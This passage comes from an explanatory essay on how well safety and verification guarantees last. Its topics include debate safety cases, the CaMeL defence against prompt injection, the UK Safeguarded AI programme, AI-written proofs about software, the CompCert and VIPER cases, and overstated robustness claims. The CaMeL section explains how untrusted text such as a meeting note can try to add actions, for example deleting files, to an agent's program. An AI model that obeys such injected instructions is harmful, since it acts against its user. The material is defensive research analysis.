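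Each repair replaced an unrealistic assumption with a weaker one, and none of the three theorems has turned out to be false. All three concern what the best strategy can achieve, so a developer needs separate evidence that training has produced debaters who come close to it. That evidence matters because researchers have begun to base safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use) on debate, as in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

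### CaMeL, a guarantee that doesn't rely on the model

Language models now work as agents that read e-mail, search files and send messages for a user. The text they read can contain instructions from someone else, and they may follow those instructions. This is called prompt injection. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but the evidence that they will is only empirical.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the protection outside the model:

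1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools it needs.
2. Another model reads the untrusted text and picks out the values the program asks for, but it can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and blocks the call or asks the user if the policy doesn't allow it.

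Suppose a user asks the agent to send the March sales figures to Ann, whose address is in a meeting note. The program looks up the address, finds the file and sends it. The note can't add a step that deletes files, because the model that wrote the program never saw the note. The note could still contain a false address, but if the policy allows sales figures to go only to colleagues, the interpreter will refuse to send them to an outsider.

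As long as CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add actions that the program doesn't contain, and the interpreter won't pass data directly to a recipient the policy forbids. Both guarantees hold however badly the language models behave. The shields described earlier protect learning agents in a similar way.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that what the agent reads is true. If the note gives the wrong colleague's address, the agent may send the file to the wrong person, and if a web page contains false information, the agent may give the user a false summary. Someone also has to write policies that match what the user wants. The design makes agents less useful too, because they struggle with requests such as "do whatever this e-mail asks", where the right actions depend on untrusted text.

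*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, which has features that make it hard to trace where information goes. For example, if a program stops early because of an error that depends on private data, the stop reveals something about the data even if the program never sends them. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions, which would allow stronger guarantees about information flow. It also describes CaMeL as a complement to existing defences such as sandboxes. A sandbox controls only which services an agent can use, such as e-mail, and CaMeL adds a check on where the data in each tool call came from.

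### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted to extend guarantees from data flows to what an AI does in the world. Their proposal combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. For example, an AI that balances a power grid would need a mathematical description of how the grid responds, a limit on the probability of a blackout, and a program that checks whether the AI's plan stays within that limit.

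Some researchers who propose safety guarantees for more capable AI argue that if AI systems become as dangerous as other safety-critical systems, they should be held to rules at least as strict as the high standards those systems already have to meet. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer would have to show that the system is safe. The researchers say their approach could plausibly produce AI that has such guarantees and remains competitive with AI that has none.

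The hardest part is the world model. The racing car described earlier had a correct proof but still crashed more often where its lidar behaved differently from the model. A model of a power grid also has to cover equipment faults, weather and the people who use the grid, and most other places where AI might act would be harder still to model. Verification is also difficult, even for networks of 300 neurons that steer a simulated aircraft, and current language models are vastly larger.

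Supporters have replies to both problems. In *Safeguarded AI*, from the UK government's research programme on this approach, Ammann concedes that finding a direct proof for a network that controls a power grid may be infeasible. Ammann suggests training a second network to serve as a certificate, like the learned Lyapunov functions described earlier, because checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding it. For errors in the world model, the programme proposes a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model, and a backup controller to take over. One suggested form of specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

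These replies are reasonable, but each leaves something out. A monitor can react only to discrepancies it measures, and possibly only after the harm has begun. The backup controller must be safe in a situation that the model may not describe. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Ammann lists this, and the question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use, as open problems for social science as well as mathematics.

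### What happened to the UK programme

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that blocks anything that has not passed verification.

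Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025, the programme abandoned a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. The programme moved the competition's £18 million to building tools for mathematical proof.

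ARIA cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the reason was that the rapid progress of AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

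The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. They will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including both systems that contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal was a research plan, not a theorem about a particular system, so none of this refutes it. But the programme has cut back its work on an AI that acts in the physical world under a proved limit on harm, which would have tested the proposal most directly. Its current projects aim to prove properties of software, and such proofs advanced quickly in 2026.

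### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Even a very long fuzz test covers almost none of the possible inputs, because the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

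The project turned each test into a claim about all those inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it worked like this:

1. Take a fuzz test and compile it, together with the library code it uses, for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. State as a formal property that the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
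3. Have Claude write a proof.
4. Check the proof with the kernel of Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks, whereas this kind of verification had historically taken experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

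The proved property is much narrower than the aim Anthropic states when introducing the project, "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs". It covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. A program that returns the wrong answer without crashing can still satisfy it. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with all its code in one file, a fixed amount of memory, and a processor and operating system that behave as modelled. They don't cover faults caused by running several threads at once, by loading other libraries during execution or by the hardware.

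The proofs for these libraries don't cover the compiled code that most phones and servers run, because those devices have Arm or x86 processors. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired version. Anthropic also tried other targets besides the 123 libraries but could not prove them, and it is publishing their specifications.

OpenNET reports that in the same project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that it follows the language's semantics, a formal specification of what each instruction does. The researchers compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases and differed for about 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The proof shows only that the new interpreter follows the specification, so the evidence that it matches the Python people actually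 use comes from these tests.

In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved stronger properties of a single program, the software behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. They used AI agents to verify its machine code for the Arm processors found in most phones. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The researchers describe these as the first proofs to connect such security properties to the unmodified code of a widely used program of this kind.

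In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The phrase can describe both a library that doesn't crash in a fuzz test and a messaging program that doesn't leak secrets, although the second guarantee matters far more to users. Keles is optimistic about these methods but doesn't treat the label as a reason to trust a system.

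AI has made proofs much easier to write, but a proof still covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing models and specifications has become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but Ammann also expects human checking to concentrate on specifications and assumptions. In the Signal project, a program can check the 6.5 million lines of proof, but the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, which is more than 500 pages to review at 50 lines per page.

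## Which ways of stating a claim helped it last?

The wording of a claim affects whether anyone notices that it is false, and whether people rely on a true claim where it doesn't apply. The cases so far suggest several habits that might help, but they are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show that a habit caused a claim to last. Ordinary software and hardware offer a useful comparison because researchers there have tested verified and unverified systems in the same way.

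### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten others:

1. A tool called Csmith writes a random C program that has only one correct result under the rules of the language.
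2. Several compilers translate the program, and the computer runs each translation.
3. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote shows which.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others, including CompCert, part of which had been proved correct. In one program, CompCert's compiled code evaluated as false a check that −1 was less than or equal to a value of 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from a gap in the specification, which left out a limit on the size of a number in PowerPC instructions.

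CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong translations. The same test found bugs in the middle stages of every unverified compiler, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence for the proof, but only for the kinds of program that Csmith generates, which leave out floating-point numbers, strings and recursion, among other things.

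### Verified and unverified servers

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, and these were also outside the parts with proofs. For comparison, they reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

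"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" uses redundancy to explain why verified code had fewer bugs than the code connecting it to the network and the disk. A programming mistake in verified code can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. The connecting code has no such second check. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the study found no bugs in its connecting code.

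The same figures show that a protocol proof covers only a small share of reported bugs. Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the reports for the unverified systems, while management tools and single-machine storage accounted for 70%. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other methods at the same cost. Neither study makes that comparison.

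### The "proven" VIPER chip

In the 1980s, three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a UK Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a simple microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. They called it VIPER, for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability" (it is unrelated to the tree-extraction algorithm of the same name). MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes their plan for a chain of proofs connecting four descriptions of the chip: what each instruction should do, the steps in carrying it out, a diagram of the main components, and the individual logic gates.

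At the end of 1986, the team wrote that they had used formal methods to prove that the gates matched the specification, although they stated in the same article that part of the chain was unfinished. Companies soon began to sell the chip and its software. One of them, Charter Technologies, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification.

NASA commissioned a check of this claim. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found very different kinds of support for different links:

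| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Instructions to execution steps | A machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, with over a million steps |
| Instructions to component diagram | An unfinished proof by Cohn, whose remaining results the designers read through without finding obvious errors |
| Component diagram to logic gates | More than 6,000 simulated test patterns, with no proof that they covered every case |

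They concluded that VIPER was "extensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified. The specification also left out some of the chip's safety features, such as stopping when the memory fails to respond.

One of the designers had proved the first link by hand before Cohn did. Cohn's work showed that the hand proof was wrong, because the description of the execution steps contained errors. For example, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chips did not have these errors. Cohn suggests in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. If so, a proof about this description provides little assurance about the chips they made.

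In January 1991, Charter took the Ministry to court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before a judge could hear the case. MacKenzie stresses that nobody had found a bug in the chips. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended the claim of proof on the grounds that most of mathematics also rests on informal proofs. He was right about mathematics, but a mathematician would hardly accept a check of 6,000 cases without an argument that no others mattered. The chip may well have behaved exactly as specified, but the claim misdescribed the evidence for it.

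### Giving the range and the numbers

Athalye and colleagues advise researchers to make specific, testable claims. Their example is a claim of 90% accuracy when an attacker with full access to the network can change each pixel by up to 0.031. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned this advice into general guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which includes a checklist of common mistakes. They treat the threat model as part of the defence and argue that a claim without one is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also count an attack as a break only if it stays within the stated threat model.

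Thermometer encoding came with a stated range and accuracy, and an attack within that range refuted the claim. The 1958 slogan about Rosenblatt's perceptron stated neither, and nobody could strictly disprove it. Stating the range made thermometer encoding's failure visible but did not prevent it. A stated range also helps keep true claims from being wrongly judged false. Ghiasi and colleagues could tell that their Shadow Attack had left the smoothing certificates correct because each certificate came with a radius.

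A claim may specify exactly which conditions it covers and still not cover the ones its user faces. Carlini and colleagues call limits on pixel distance "highly limited" as a description of real attackers. They still defend research that uses these limits, because a defence that fails even under them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

### Naming the arithmetic and the software

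Abadi and colleagues noted that their privacy analysis assumed examples were picked independently, but many researchers ignored this in their papers. Most developers of privacy software likewise overlooked Mironov's warning about rounded sums. Both disclosures gave later researchers a specific gap to measure, but neither stopped the mistake from spreading.

Building an assumption into a certifier's calculation keeps users from overlooking it, as they might if it were only stated in a paper. Murray's repaired robustness certifier does this by subtracting an allowance for rounding at a stated precision. MIPVerify made no such allowance, and Jia and Rinard refuted some of its certificates.

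Some assumptions are too broad for a program to calculate, so they can only be stated in words. Cohn asks anyone who calls a device "verified" to state three things: how detailed the verified description is, what it assumes about normal operation, and which features it leaves out. It would have been true to say that VIPER was verified "at the major state level", meaning the level of execution steps, but Cohn adds that this would have meant little because the proof at that level didn't examine how the chip does arithmetic.

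### Saying whether the support is a proof, a sample or an estimate

Cohen and colleagues state the chance that sampling error makes a smoothing certificate wrong, so a few wrong certificates don't refute their claim. CLEVER's scores are distances, like the radii in smoothing certificates, but they come with no stated chance of error, and readers could mistake them for bounds.

Stating exactly what had been checked would have prevented the failure of the claim about the VIPER chip. Critics objected to the word "proof" rather than to anything the chip did, so a claim of one machine-checked link and extensive simulation would have given them little to refute. The Ministry of Defence soon adopted this distinction in its April 1991 standard for safety-critical software, which separates a "Formal Proof", in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, from a "Rigorous Argument"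 of the kind found in scientific papers. The Ministry stated that a rigorous argument was no substitute for a formal proof.

### Publishing code and models

Complete source code was available for four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018. Their attacks broke three of the four, but the fourth, the stronger of the two adversarial training methods, held up. Publishing the code therefore didn't distinguish the defences that lasted from those that failed.

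Releasing the code and trained model with a claim made it much quicker to check. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the 2018 defences took five times as long as attacking them. They ask researchers to release a simple script that runs the whole defence on one input, and the exact trained model behind the published figures, because a retrained one may behave differently.

Published code tends to look worse than unpublished code because outsiders can audit it. The 2026 audit that reported 13 privacy violations examined open-source libraries, and nobody knows how many a similar audit of private code would find. VIPER's designers also put their design in the public domain, and Cohn gives them credit for that. However, Cohn's findings did not reach everyone who needed them. According to a press report that Windley (1990) circulated on a mailing list, Charter claimed that it first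 saw Cohn's critical report in mid-1989, about a year after RSRE had received it.

### Attacking one's own claim

Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to defeat it themselves. Running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defences. Random testing is weaker still, because a system that fails on one in a billion inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random tests.

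A failed attack may also just be a faulty attack, so they recommend tests of the attack itself:

- Allowing larger changes should make it succeed more often.
- With very large changes, the classifier should do no better than guessing.
- Attacks that use the gradient should beat attacks that don't. If they do worse, the defence is probably hiding the gradient without removing the weakness.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" warns that a defence can pass every item on the paper's checklist and still be unsound, and that some of the strongest defences don't pass them all.

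Backpropagation Clipping, a training method, added far too little noise, and its developers could have caught the error before publication with several hours of computing. Murray did attack his own certifier and then repair it, but only a year after the first version came out. Attacking one's own method is the habit most likely to prevent a false claim, because it can expose the error before anyone relies on the claim. Its successes are also the hardest to count, since researchers rarely publish the claims they abandoned.

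Proofs also need testing, through attacks on the specification and the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that damages a verified program, for instance by disabling a line, and then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. They also gave verifiers programs that should fail verification. One verifier reported success when a user interrupted it halfway through. Their complete set of tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. In another project, a check could never fail because it ran only if a message read "Uploaded" and then checked only that the message was not empty. It should have checked that the photo had arrived.

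### Checking assumptions during use

CompCert's specification for PowerPC left out the size limit on numbers inside instructions because its developers expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject any number that was too large. When a Csmith test led CompCert to produce such a number, the assembler rejected it, so no faulty program resulted. One of the verified distributed systems relied on a single read fetching a whole request, but nothing checked that it did, and the server crashed.

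Both assumptions were false in some cases, and the check then gave an error message instead of a possibly wrong answer. VIPER's designers used the same idea. The chip halts if it encounters an illegal instruction or an unexpected arithmetic overflow, and a later version runs in pairs that stop if their results differ.

Such checks work only for assumptions that the system can observe. The racing car crashed because its lidar registered a reflective wall as open space. To catch this error, a monitor would have needed another way to detect the wall, or at least a rule for recognising suspicious readings.

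### Choosing a name no stronger than the theorem

People who retell a result often keep its title or slogan but drop its qualifications. The abstract of Steinhardt and colleagues' "Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" states the assumptions behind its limits on data poisoning, but the title omits them, and a later paper cited the work for a type of defence that others had broken. AI summaries may make this worse. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries 'exaggerate findings', study warns* (2025) describes a study in which AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the results much more often than the original authors did.

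The gap between what was proved and how it was described was even larger for the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2009, its developers completed a proof about roughly 7,500 lines of code. A press account quoted in Schneier's *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness* described the kernel as "100 per cent bug-free and therefore immune to crashes and failures". Yang and colleagues note that a faulty C compiler can undermine such a proof, because the proof concerns the source code rather than the instructions the processor runs.

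Differential privacy has a better naming convention because a complete statement of the guarantee includes ε. A company that announces ε = 8 tells readers who know the scale how weak its worst-case protection is. It can still choose a large ε or leave the number out of its advertising. Cautious wording doesn't protect users either. Achiam and colleagues promised only "near-constraint satisfaction", and their algorithm still exceeded the constraint limit in Safety Gym.

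### Do weak claims last because they say little?

Careful wording usually makes a claim more modest, and modest claims are harder to refute. The theorem behind Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) algorithm has survived partly because its bound is so loose. Lasting is therefore not a sufficient test of a claim, because researchers could pass it by claiming almost nothing.

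This objection applies to some of the surviving claims, but not all. The perceptron theorem and the Laplace mechanism's privacy guarantee are both strong claims with clear conditions. CompCert's proof ruled out bugs that were otherwise likely, since every other compiler in the test had bugs in the corresponding stages. A claim's survival is impressive when similar systems without the guarantee fail the same test, so CompCert's record is better evidence than that of CPO's theorem.

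Narrow claims are also less useful in practice. A true statement about single outputs of a network gives limited help to a buyer who needs a safe aircraft. In the late 1980s, Cohn guessed that proofs about abstract designs still contributed little to the reliability of real systems, compared with staff training, mechanical parts and everything else that can go wrong. Cullen and colleagues similarly worry that the word "guarantee" may lead users of certified classifiers to neglect other protection.

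### Pressure towards strong words

Researchers still have reasons to choose stronger words. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) notes that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received over 10,000 submissions for 2025 and nearly 20,000 for 2026, and argues that competition for attention rewards overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026) points to the same pressure in abstracts and introductions, which most readers see first.

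YongKyung Oh argues in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) that a higher average score often can't support the claim that one model is the best. According to PulseAugur's *AI research paper critiques state-of-the-art claims*, the paper covers ten sets of benchmarks. In over half of the comparisons between top models, the claimed lead was inconsistent across tasks or came from a few unusual datasets.

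The largest count comes from social science, where Calvin Isch and colleagues (2026) classified 194,631 articles that relied only on data from a single point in time, according to Silicon Canals. Such data are poor evidence of cause and effect, but 46.3% of the articles described their results in causal language in the title or abstract. The share was near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and passed 60% by 2024. Neither study counted overstated proofs or certificates, so the rate for safety guarantees is unknown.

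Financial interests can add to the pressure to overstate a claim. The Office of Naval Research was paying for Rosenblatt's work when it announced in 1958 that he had "proven" his concept. Charter had bought a licence to sell VIPER products, and the claim of proof distinguished the chip from faster rivals that had been in use longer. These cases show that funders and sellers sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported, but not how often.

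People who overstate a claim usually face little penalty. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that nobody has to answer for the social benefits that machine learning papers promise. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers is an exception, because an incorrect answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns.
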